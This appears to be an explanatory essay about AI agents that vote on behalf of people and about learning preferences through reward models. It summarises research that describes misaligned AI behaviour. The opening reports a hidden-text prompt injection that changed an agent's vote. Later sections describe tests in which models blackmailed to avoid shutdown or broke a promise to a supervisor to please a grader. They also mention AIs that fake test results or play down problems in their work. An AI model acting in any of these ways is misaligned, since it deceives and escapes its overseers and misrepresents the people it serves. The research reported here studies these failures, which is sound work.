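An agent can also be wrong without being unsure, so a rule of asking the voter when unsure won't stop an attack that leaves the agent confident. For *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, Hall gave a Claude Opus 4.5 agent a statement of his political views and showed it a shareholder proposal about human rights risks at Microsoft. It recommended voting no, for reasons he agreed with. Hall then hid invented claims in the proposal that large investors supported it, using characters people can't see, and the agent switched to yes.

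Hall recommends warning users whenever small changes in a proposal's wording would change the agent's recommendation. An agent could check for this before each vote by rewording the proposal several ways, and consult Anna if its ballot changed. Hall also expects a few companies to supply most voting agents, in which case campaigners would write their proposals to suit those companies' models. He concludes that people should use such agents as one adviser among several and not let them vote unsupervised.

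The systems already in use differ considerably from Buterin's idea. Hall writes that JPMorgan is reportedly replacing outside voting advisers for $7 trillion in client assets with an AI system called Proxy IQ. Blockful's *Exploring AI Potential in DAO Governance* describes agents that vote in the ENS DAO according to declared biases, such as a preference for funding public goods. Members can choose an agent whose bias they like or write a new one. Neither system is presented as a model of what a particular absent person wants.

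### What happened on HABERMOLT

HABERMOLT, the discussion website introduced in the first section, builds each agent around an individual user. On a schedule the user sets, the agent looks through the open discussions and joins those for which it judges its interview notes sufficient. It writes an opinion, may propose a consensus statement, and ranks all the proposed statements. The site picks a winner by comparing statements in pairs. When a new statement arrives, the site places it in the middle of each ranking already submitted, and the agents can move it later.

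By May 2026 the site had hosted 140 discussions and 2,404 opinions. Low and colleagues' similarity scores, two of which appear in the first section, compare opinions within each discussion.

| How the agent wrote the opinion | Opinions | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| From its notes, without the user | 766 | 0.745 |
| On the user's own software, outside the site | 107 | 0.747 |
| After interviewing the user on the topic | 33 | 0.649 |

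The agents in the middle row probably ran on a wider range of language models, but their opinions were just as similar. Low and colleagues therefore doubt that the similarity comes from one model's tendencies.

The comparison includes only a small number of interviews, and users were not randomly assigned to them. People who complete an interview may hold more distinctive views or choose topics on which opinions differ more. Variety is also an imperfect measure of accuracy, since an agent can write something distinctive that its user doesn't believe.

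Agents with longer notes wrote opinions that were slightly more similar to other opinions (a correlation of +0.15). Users with long notes may be unusually similar to one another, which would also produce this result.

The site instructs agents to say that they have no clear position when their notes give no clear signal. But in the discussion where 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase, most agents evidently took a position. The instructions also require agents to open with a clear claim and avoid words such as "however", which may explain why one of the most common complaints was that claims were too strong. Users softened these claims, for example by changing "essential" to "supporting". Other users added considerations that the agent had left out, or asked for simpler language.

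Only eight of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by the site ever revised one. A language model compared each agent's actions with the agent's notes, and the site sent each user a weekly email about the action the model judged most likely to misrepresent them. This kind of check can't catch mistakes in the notes themselves.

Details of what users corrected come from only 12 exchanges, and about half of the correction requests followed a one-off email about actions the researchers had picked as risky. Users saved a new version in nine exchanges and gave up in three. One user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent conceded the point but still argued for a world government, and the user left without saving.

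Most corrections also updated the agent's notes, so they affected its future opinions but not the ones it had already written in similar discussions. A user would have to find and fix those one at a time, which takes longer the more active the agent has been.

Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a consensus statement in ten discussions. The site's own method produced the statements that best matched the agents' notes and opinions, but they were vague. Two language models acting as judges gave them 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for practical detail, compared with 3.9 and 2.9 for statements from a single model told to be specific. The judges worked from what the agents had recorded, so these results can't show whether users would have recognised the statements as their own.

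### What silence tells the agent

It would be convenient to treat a ballot that Anna doesn't correct as one she approves of. Suppose agents are right 70% of the time, one person in ten checks every ballot and corrects every mistake, and the other nine never look. If Anna stays silent, the chance that her agent voted correctly is

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 72%

The voter's silence raises the chance that the agent has read her view of cycle lanes correctly by only two points, to 72%. The chance is still about 72% after the agent has voted on cycle lanes ten times without hearing from her, because if it has misread her, she is probably someone who never checks its votes. If half of all people checked, the chance would be 82%.

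If an agent casts ballots for Anna and adds the ones she doesn't correct to her record, it will mostly be learning from its own guesses. If she takes part one time in ten, the agent will have cast nine tenths of the ballots in that record. Treating them as her choices would greatly increase its confidence in its first guesses without any new evidence.

Designers could instead have the agent ask Anna about a few past ballots, chosen at random. The riskiest ballots are the most useful to correct, but only a random selection shows how often the agent is wrong overall. The agent should also ask Anna why she is correcting it, as Low and colleagues suggest. If it misunderstood her, it should revise what it inferred from her earlier ballots. If she has changed her mind, those ballots reflected her views when she cast them but are now a poorer guide.

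Few people will check their agents if the outcome doesn't affect them. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* (July 2026), Low and Oscar Duys write that getting users to return to HABERMOLT was at least as hard as representing them. Its discussions had no direct consequences for users, so people might pay more attention to an agent that helped decide their rent or taxes.

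### How questions shape answers

Low and Duys give an example from a discussion about banning social media for people under 15. A parent supports a ban when an agent asks how worried they are about children's mental health online, but leans against one when it asks whether the state should decide what teenagers may do. The example is an illustration, not experimental evidence. The agent also has influence through what it chooses to write down and how it interprets vague answers.

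Active elicitation could make the problem worse, because it selects questions the agent is unsure about. Anna may be unsure about many of the same questions, and wording has the most influence on people without a settled view. Students in the Stanford class found that they often didn't know what they thought about an issue. Sometimes the AI put into words a principle they recognised as their own, but at other times they felt they were letting it do their thinking.

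An agent could ask an important question in two opposing ways and treat conflicting answers as a sign that Anna hasn't decided. It could also vary the wording at random across residents. The wording would still affect each person's answer, but it would not bias all the town's agents in the same direction.

The risk may grow with time. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) calls for research into the point at which people go from consulting an AI system to deferring to it, and warns of a loop in which AI shapes people's decisions and then learns from them. Anna's agent could create such a loop on its own. If its summary of her views persuades her, her next ballot will match the summary, and the agent's measured accuracy will rise even if its first guess was poor.

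### Whether a delegate makes people vote less

An agent that votes for Anna gives her less reason to vote herself. If relying on it cuts her participation from one vote in ten to one in twenty, the agent has half as many of her ballots to learn from and would do worse.

The model by Chen and colleagues, introduced in the first section, covers how much people tell their agents given the effort it takes, but not whether they vote. In the model, telling an agent everything takes infinite effort, so nobody does.

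Suppose Anna and Ben each want a result three steps above the agents' prior, and the result is the average of what their agents ask for. With the cost function that Chen and colleagues use in their simulations, each reveals 67% of their preferences because they partly rely on the other's effort, so the result is two steps above the prior. If Ben wanted a result three steps below the prior, both would reveal 89%, because each would have to offset the other's influence on the result.

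It is possible to extend this calculation from two people to n. If everyone is d steps from the prior and β measures the effort of communicating, the share that each person reveals is

1 − √(nβ / 2d²) if they all agree, and 1 − nβ / 2d² if they are evenly split

With β = 1 and d = 3, both shares reach zero at 18 people. In any larger group, people who care only about the result tell their agents nothing, whether they agree or not. One person has too little effect on the result, which is also why questions looked worthless in a large town. But many people vote in large elections, so they must have other motives, and these might also lead them to answer an agent's questions.

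In this model, agents leave voters better off only when taking part directly takes a lot of effort. When Anna and Ben agree, that effort has to exceed about 2.1 units each, which is the sum of 1.1 units for briefing an agent and a loss of 1.0 from the worse decision.

*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites two experiments by Mooers and colleagues, one in a laboratory and one online, which suggest that people readily delegate their votes to other people. In both, the groups made worse decisions than they would have if everyone had voted or if people had been free to abstain instead of delegating. But the questions had correct answers, and human delegates, unlike agents that learn voters' preferences, don't need their delegators' ballots to learn from.

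Other evidence suggests that many people would rather act for themselves. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews experiments in which people chose or programmed agents to play games for them. In one, a group had to contribute enough to avert a shared loss, and most participants said afterwards that they would prefer to play the game themselves. The review suggests that unequal winnings may be the reason.

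Saving people time may not be enough to get answers from them. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) found that money, time and education did not affect people's willingness to join organised political discussions, while interest in politics did. It also found an "AI penalty", with people less willing to take part when AI was involved. If interviews by agents follow the same pattern, people who skip votes out of indifference will skip the interviews too.

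None of this shows directly whether people with an artificial delegate vote less. A town could find out by giving agents to a random half of its residents and comparing how often people in each half cast their own votes. The town should also count answered questions, because an agent that got three fewer ballots but ten more useful answers would have more information about its voter's preferences.

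### Predicting a vote and having the authority to cast it

Even if Anna's sister can predict Anna's ballot 95% of the time, she isn't allowed to cast it for her. Predicting someone's vote correctly doesn't give anyone the right to act on the prediction, and Low and Duys acknowledge that learning what someone would prefer is very different from holding a mandate. A delegate can also have that right without sharing the voter's views. Pirate Party delegates had often disagreed with their future delegators, but they could vote on their behalf because the delegators had chosen them.

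The obvious reply is that Anna can choose her agent in the same way. Estonia is preparing something similar outside elections, with a plan to give AI agents digital identities. Ilves (2026) explains in *Built for Delegation* that the plan extends the system through which people already authorise others to act for them, and gives the agents no rights of their own. An agent with such a mandate votes because Anna authorised it to, however well it predicts her preferences.

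This reply works only if Anna actually chose. A town that assigned an agent to every resident would have no mandate from those who never responded, and they are the people it most wants to include. It couldn't argue that they would probably have agreed, because that would again replace their decision with a prediction. Even if Anna did consent, she may want help with playgrounds and bus stops but not with changes to the town's constitution, and permission she gave five years ago may no longer reflect what she wants.

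The permission would stay current if she could review each ballot before it counts, vote in person, or dismiss the agent at any time. These safeguards work only if she uses them. If more than 90% of people never revise anything, as on HABERMOLT, a right of review mostly protects the few who exercise it. Dismissing the agent also can't change votes that the town has already decided.

*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* takes the stricter view that AI should help citizens express themselves and understand each other, but should not speak for them. This avoids the question of whether an AI has the authority to speak for someone, but it doesn't help people who don't take part. Low and Duys reply that they want to include people whom existing procedures leave out because of cost, without replacing anyone who already takes part.

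A town could compromise by letting an agent's authority lapse after, say, ten consecutive ballots without a response from its owner. For someone who misses 90% of votes, the agent would cast about 65% of the missed ballots. For someone who misses 98%, it would cast only about 18%, and the rest would stay blank. If answering a question also restarted the count, that person could keep the agent active with a two-minute reply every ten votes.

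## The same shortage in training AI systems from human feedback

Developers of AI systems also have to infer people's preferences from a small number of choices. People rate only a small fraction of a chatbot's answers, and a company that trains on those ratings has to estimate how users would have rated the rest. The table matches each part of this problem to its counterpart in voting through an artificial delegate.

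| Voting through an artificial delegate | Training from human feedback |
|---|---|
| Delegator | User |
| Ballot | Comparison, in which a person picks the better of two outputs |
| Missed vote | Output that nobody rated |
| Estimated weights | Reward model, which scores outputs |
| Artificial delegate | Trained model |

The comparison with voting is weakest for missing data. Anna missed a vote that the town had put to her, so her absence may reveal something about her views. Most of a chatbot's outputs have no rating because nobody asked for one. If the company picks outputs at random and every rater answers, the missing ratings are missing at random. If it relies on users who choose to click a rating button, it has the same problem as a town with low turnout. Some companies pay raters instead of asking users, so most users have no record at all, like residents who have never voted.

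### How a reward model learns

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. From many such choices, the company trains a reward model, which gives every output a score. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the reward model predicts that a rater prefers A with probability

σ(r(A) − r(B))

This is the earlier logistic model for pairs, with a neural network in place of the weighted sum of listed features. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that the rater prefers A is 73%. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The company then trains the language model to write answers with high scores, which takes no further human judgements.

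*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) notes that a reward model often needs thousands to hundreds of thousands of comparisons. No single user provides that many, so developers usually pool everyone's choices to train one shared reward model.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% prefer another. A system that always gives the more popular answer disappoints 49% of users every time. A system that gives each answer as often as people prefer it disappoints everyone about half the time. A system that could tell the two groups apart could satisfy everyone.

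### More raters or more judgements from each

Barreto and colleagues work out how much a developer can learn from m raters who make n judgements each. Their measure of error, the loss, runs from 0 to 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, a model's average loss on the collected judgements differs from its average loss across the whole population by at most

(1 / 3m) × [ g + √( g² + 18gm(W/n + B) ) ], where g = ln(2/δ)

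W is how much the loss varies between one person's judgements, on average, and B is how much the average loss varies from person to person. Collecting more judgements per rater (n) reduces only W/n, so with a fixed number of raters (m), the bound stays above zero however large n becomes. Adding raters brings the bound down to zero at a rate of 1/√m, even if each rater makes just one judgement, because the square root grows only about as fast as √m while the formula divides by m.

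The table shows the bound for W = 0.04, B = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

| Raters | Judgements each | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.074 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.047 |
| 100 | unlimited | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.020 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.006 |

One judgement from each of 1,000 people gives a bound half as large as unlimited judgements from 100 people. For a fixed total number of judgements, the bound is smallest when each one comes from a person newly drawn from the population. By the same reasoning, a town would learn more about its residents as a whole from 5,000 people who voted once than from 100 people who voted 50 times.

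This assumes that the raters are a random sample of the population, unlike the parents who voted in the library and playground example.

The formula also applies to a model fixed in advance. Developers normally pick the model that fits the data best. For that case, Barreto and colleagues give a larger bound that grows with the logarithm of the range of models considered. A personalised reward model allows a wider range than a shared one, so it may need more data. If everyone had the same preferences, the shared model would usually be the better choice.

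### Fitting one new person

The bound applies to an average over a population. Ten thousand people who answer one question each can show how common a preference is, but not whether a particular person has it. One answer per person also can't show which preferences go together, so a personalised reward model has to train on several answers from each of many people.

Barreto and colleagues split the problem in two. Their model gives person h's score for an output x as

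r(x) = w · φ(x)

where φ(x) is a list of feature scores for the output and w is the person's list of weights. This is the same weighted sum that Shah and colleagues' agents use, except that a neural network learns the features from the data. During training, the program learns the features and the raters' weights together. For a new person, it keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights, which is an ordinary logistic regression.

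They tested this on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 pairs of chatbot answers, with 500 simulated new users. Each user liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. About 30 comparisons were enough to learn a new user's preferences well. With ten comparisons, the method predicted about 70% of choices. Two large language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did no better than chance when given the same ten examples. Both models are now old, and few real people judge an answer by its number of adverbs.

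Thirty comparisons is still a lot for someone who rarely votes, especially if each ballot is a single yes or no.

The experiment also included a model that learned its features without data on which rater made each choice. Fitting new weights for each user then brought no improvement over the shared model. This is a difficulty for towns with secret ballots, because a town that stores ballots without linking those from the same person can learn which proposals are popular but not which preferences people tend to hold together.

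### What a few answers can achieve

Shenfeld and colleagues use the same structure, which they call reward factorisation. Their method also selects which questions to ask, and 15 answers to selected questions worked as well as more than 40 answers to random ones. They tested it on two datasets. In Attributes, a language model simulated 84 users with two traits each, such as a preference for short or informal answers. PRISM records how about 1,500 real people from many countries judged answers from language models. The method requires participants to have rated the same answers, but those in PRISM had not, so the researchers used a language model to add simulated judgements.

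With fewer than ten answers from a new user, reward factorisation was 10% to 15% better than a single shared model at telling preferred responses from rejected ones. The measure was AUC-ROC, which is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation. Training a separate model for each user took about 25 times as many answers to reach the same performance.

Shenfeld and colleagues also recruited 28 volunteers to choose between two answers to each of 30 prompts. The method learned from each volunteer's first 15 choices. In the other 15, the volunteers preferred its personalised answers to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This result is encouraging, especially since the features came from simulated users. But the study did not compare these answers with ones personalised for a different volunteer, so part of the gain could come from changes that most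 people would like.

Later tests of reward factorisation were less favourable. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, compared it with their new method, a shared model and several other personalised methods. They used three datasets: PRISM, TL;DR (a set of Reddit summaries) and PersonalLLM, whose simulated users combine several reward models. On the most varied PersonalLLM users, reward factorisation predicted 94.4% of choices for people in its training data but only 81.1% for new people. The shared model, which ignored individual differences, predicted 90.5% for new people. Fitting a model to a person with too little data can therefore be worse than not personalising at all.

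Lee and colleagues' own method adds an estimate of uncertainty. It represents each person as a range of possible mixes of preference types that all users share, and more informative answers narrow that range further. Its predictions are less confident when a person's weights are spread over types that disagree about an output. The method reached 95.1% for new PersonalLLM users. On PRISM, where people averaged only 5.7 conversations, it reached 61.6%, compared with 60.2% for the shared model.

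That gain on PRISM is small, and much of the larger gain that Shenfeld and colleagues reported may come from their simulated judgements. The uncertainty estimates were more clearly useful. On PRISM, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 8.4 points to 2.7. An agent needs this kind of improvement to decide whether to vote, ask the person or leave a ballot blank, even if its best guess is no more accurate.

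### Learning from outputs that nobody rated

In *PerSPL*, Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) try to make up for missing ratings by training on unrated outputs. Their program uses a person's few comparisons to learn which scores go with outputs the person chose and which go with outputs they rejected. It then labels unrated outputs as liked or disliked by that person, discards those with uncertain labels and trains on the rest.

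Comparing two answers to the same prompt determines only the difference between their scores. A model could give the chosen and rejected answers 101 and 100 for one prompt, and 1 and 0 for another. It would rank both pairs correctly, but the first prompt's rejected answer would score far above the second prompt's chosen answer. The program therefore pushes the average score of each pair towards zero, which makes scores for different prompts comparable.

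Xu and colleagues compared the program with two shared models and five personalised ones. The table shows how many of new users' choices each predicted correctly.

| Dataset | Users | Comparisons from each new user | Best shared model | Best other personalised method | PerSPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | Simulated | 9 | 89.0% | 94.0% | 95.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | Simulated from human ratings | 10 | 67.4% | 70.9% | 71.2% |
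| TL;DR | Real | 50 | 64.6% | 69.8% | 70.1% |
| Chatbot Arena | Real | 12 | 78.1% | 78.4% | 81.0% |

The gains over a shared model were 5.5 points for the real users in TL;DR and 2.9 points for those in Chatbot Arena, though each had only about 20 new users. Very little of the gain seems to come from the unrated outputs. In four tests on HelpSteer2 and TL;DR, a version that used only the labelled comparisons was 0.1 to 0.7 points less accurate for new users than the full program.

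A small gain is unsurprising because the program labels these outputs itself, like an agent that adds uncorrected ballots to its voter's record. When Xu and colleagues left out the step that makes scores comparable, the extra labels reduced accuracy for people in the training data by 2.9 to 6.5 points. The method also needs some real comparisons from every user, so it can't help someone who has never rated an output.

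### How much room there is to personalise

Personalisation can help only if people disagree and each person is fairly consistent. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets and measured how well the majority's choice predicted each person's. For the five most active raters in the TL;DR dataset, the majority's choice matched theirs 81% to 87% of the time. That leaves little room for personalisation to improve predictions, given that even a perfect model of the people in the earlier kidney study could match only 80% to 94% of their answers.

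Simulated users can disagree with each other much more than real people do, and they never contradict themselves. In the version of PersonalLLM that Dong and colleagues used, the majority's choice matched an individual user's choice only 33% of the time. Results on such data probably overstate how much personalisation would help real people on average. They may still be a fair guide for people with unusual views, who stand to benefit most.

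Headline scores can also be misleading. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write two good answers to each question, one that met a particular person's requirements and one that avoided them. The best reward model picked the right answer 75.94% of the time. But the models received no information about the person in this test, so the score doesn't measure how well they use such information. Human checkers also rated the wrong answers slightly lower on general quality, which may have helped the models identify them.

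### Preferences and mistakes

All these methods treat a person's choices as evidence of their preferences, apart from random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can't justify this. They describe a person by a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π:

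p(R) = π

Many combinations of p and R produce the same behaviour. Suppose Anna votes against every cycle lane.

| What Anna wants | How she votes | Her ballot |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer cycle lanes | For what she wants | no |
| More cycle lanes | For the opposite of what she wants | no |
| Nothing in particular | No, out of habit | no |

More ballots would not help, because all three explanations predict the same ballot every time. Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any reward function, some planner fits the observed behaviour. They also cite a result implying that an observer who acts on a guess about the reward function can't rule out doing at least half as badly as the worst possible policy.

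Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, doesn't resolve this ambiguity. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Reversing both the wants and the planner, as in the second row, gives an explanation of almost the same length. Some of the shortest explanations are useless, such as one in which people want exactly what they do at every moment. A realistic account of someone's biases takes longer to describe. The argument depends somewhat on the programming language, and they acknowledge that it fails in some contrived ones.

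One objection is that the argument would also imply that physics can't work. Physicists split what they observe into laws and starting conditions, and they succeed even though equally short but useless splits exist. But a physicist who only wants predictions loses nothing by choosing an odd split, whereas an AI system that pursued the reversed version of Anna's wants would harm her.

A more practical reply is to add assumptions about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and point out that people often agree on when someone is being irrational. They claim only that such assumptions can't come from observation alone. The logistic model already assumes that people err at random, and less often when the stakes are larger. Asking Anna what she wants still requires an assumption, because her answer is also behaviour, but only the mild one that people mostly mean what they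 say.

The argument hardly affects an agent whose job is to predict the ballot Anna would have cast. Such an agent votes no under all three explanations, so it never has to choose between them. Armstrong and Mindermann also assume that the observer can already predict behaviour perfectly, which an agent with five ballots is still trying to do. The shortage of ballots is a separate problem, and more ballots do solve it.

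The argument does apply if the agent is supposed to improve on Anna's ballots, for example by voting as she would after studying the question. Suppose she tends to approve whichever option comes first on the list. If the town shuffles the list, her agent can detect this habit, but it can't learn from her ballots whether to copy it. Most people would call the habit a mistake, so it is reasonable to build in the assumption that the agent should leave it out.

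The problem arises more often with reward models, because developers usually want good answers, not just the answers raters would pick. If raters prefer confident answers that they have no time to check, a reward model will score confident answers highly. Developers can't tell from the comparisons alone whether users want confidence or the raters were fooled.

### Learning from cases or from reasons

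Different motives can also explain the same choices. If Anna votes against three cycle lanes, she may dislike cycling, public spending or roadworks, and her vote on a new bus route would depend on which. Learning her reasons would answer this faster than seeing her vote on more cycle lanes.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference in training Anthropic's Claude models. The models were tested in fictional scenarios where they could reach a goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to prevent their own shutdown. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option after different kinds of training. A token is a word or part of a word.

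| Additional training data | Tokens | Unethical actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, in which an assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar cases, in which the assistant also discusses its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| More cases with values | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

In the advice conversations, a user faces the dilemma and the assistant only talks it through. Training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much data on cases, even though the conversations looked much less like the tests. The model trained on the advice conversations also did best on a broader automated audit of misaligned behaviour. Training directly on cases like the tests improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits.

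The quality of the reasons mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the advice data, a Claude model rewrote each answer to fit the company's written principles more closely. Without that step, the rate of unethical actions was 19%.

This supports asking voters for their reasons, as HABERMOLT's interviews do, instead of only collecting more ballots. But Anthropic wrote its own principles and could generate millions of words of examples from them. Anna's agent has to learn her principles from Anna, and a mistake about one of them will affect many votes. Kutasov and colleagues also ran most of their experiments on smaller and older models, and they don't claim that such training stops a model from exploiting flaws in how developers score it.

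### Pleasing the grader or serving users

A model trained on scores may learn to aim for high scores instead of serving users. This is hard to notice because both aims lead to the same behavior whenever the grader (the automated process that scores the model's outputs) rewards what users want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to separate the two. They took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training, then trained two copies of each snapshot on invented documents. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy's documents stated the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could finish its task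 only by using it.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A model that followed its developers would have broken the promise less often in the middle column, where the leadership wanted honesty. Both snapshots broke it more often there, and the effect was much stronger in the late one. Later snapshots also tended to side more with the grader on harmless coding style choices. Their behaviour changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict that did not involve the grader.

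*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper, reports that in the early snapshot, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its starting level, perhaps because so much text about honesty made the model more honest in general. Comparing the two copies largely removes this effect, since both sets of documents discuss honesty. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues also applied it to models they had trained to favour the user, the grader or the leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified which one each model favoured. The results don't show how the released version of o3 behaves, because that version also had safety training.

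A model that follows its grader may behave badly when nobody is grading it, or when the grader can't tell a good answer from one that only looks good. It may still do well on safety tests, because tests are also a form of grading. This is a reason for some caution about the low rates that Kutasov and colleagues measured, although their broader audits make it less likely that the models had only learned to recognise the tests.

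Shah and colleagues' agents could not develop this problem because they consist of only a few weights and a threshold. A delegate built on a language model might, if its developers trained it to avoid corrections. If one voter in ten checks their ballots, such training could favour an agent that is careful only with those voters. It could also favour persuasive explanations over accurate ballots.

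### One vote or heavy optimisation

Delegates are unlike trained models in how strongly they optimize for an estimate of what people want. A delegate uses its estimate to choose from a short list of options that other people wrote. Training repeatedly changes a model to raise its score from a reward model, which amounts to searching a huge number of possible outputs for the highest-scoring ones. Some of these will score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them.

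Suppose a reward model mistakenly scores one output in 1,000 higher than any honest output. If a system picks the highest-scoring of N random outputs, it has a 1 − 0.999^N chance of picking one of these mis-scored outputs.

| Outputs compared | Chance of picking one that fools the reward model |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% |

A delegate choosing among five options on a ballot is in the top row, so an estimate with rare but serious errors may be good enough. The same estimate could be disastrous as a training target. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current AI systems that write the expected test results directly into their code, train on test data, or play down problems in their work.

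Accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons is not enough to judge a reward model because, as Ma and colleagues point out, a reward model can rank existing answers well and still fail to improve the language model trained on it. The bound from Barreto and colleagues has a similar limit. It covers outputs like those that people rated, and training moves the language model away from them. Selecting from a moderate number of answers can still be useful. When Barreto and colleagues picked the best of up to 40 answers for each simulated user, the advantage of their personalised model grew with the number of answers.

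A delegate's mistake also affects only one ballot, which other residents can outvote. This protection weakens if thousands of agents use the same language model, because someone writing a proposal could test 1,000 wordings on a copy of the model and submit the one it rated highest. The agents would still choose from a short list, but that list would include a wording already selected from 1,000 for its high rating.

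### One person or many

Someone with their own delegate can inspect its estimate of their preferences and correct or dismiss it, but when a shared reward model merges many people's choices, none of them can remove their own or see how much they counted.

A town with delegates combines preferences after each agent has made its estimate, under a voting rule that residents know and can change. A shared reward model combines them during training, where people usually count in proportion to how many comparisons they provide. Suppose 100 raters prefer short answers and make 90 comparisons each, while 900 raters prefer long answers and make five each. Two thirds of the comparisons favour short answers, although 90% of the raters prefer long ones. A developer can correct this by giving each rater equal weight, but the result would then follow the majority.

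A company can often let its chatbot adapt to each user, giving Anna short answers and Ben long ones. It then doesn't have to combine their preferences, as the town does when it chooses between the library and the playground. The company needs a common policy mainly for matters that affect other people, such as which dangerous requests the chatbot should refuse.

Personalisation can interfere with such a policy. Dong and colleagues found that personalised reward models did up to 20% worse on tests of safety and reasoning. A delegate that learns only Anna's preferences is less risky in this respect, because other people's votes and the town's laws limit what her ballot can do. A chatbot that does the same has no such limits unless its developer builds them in.
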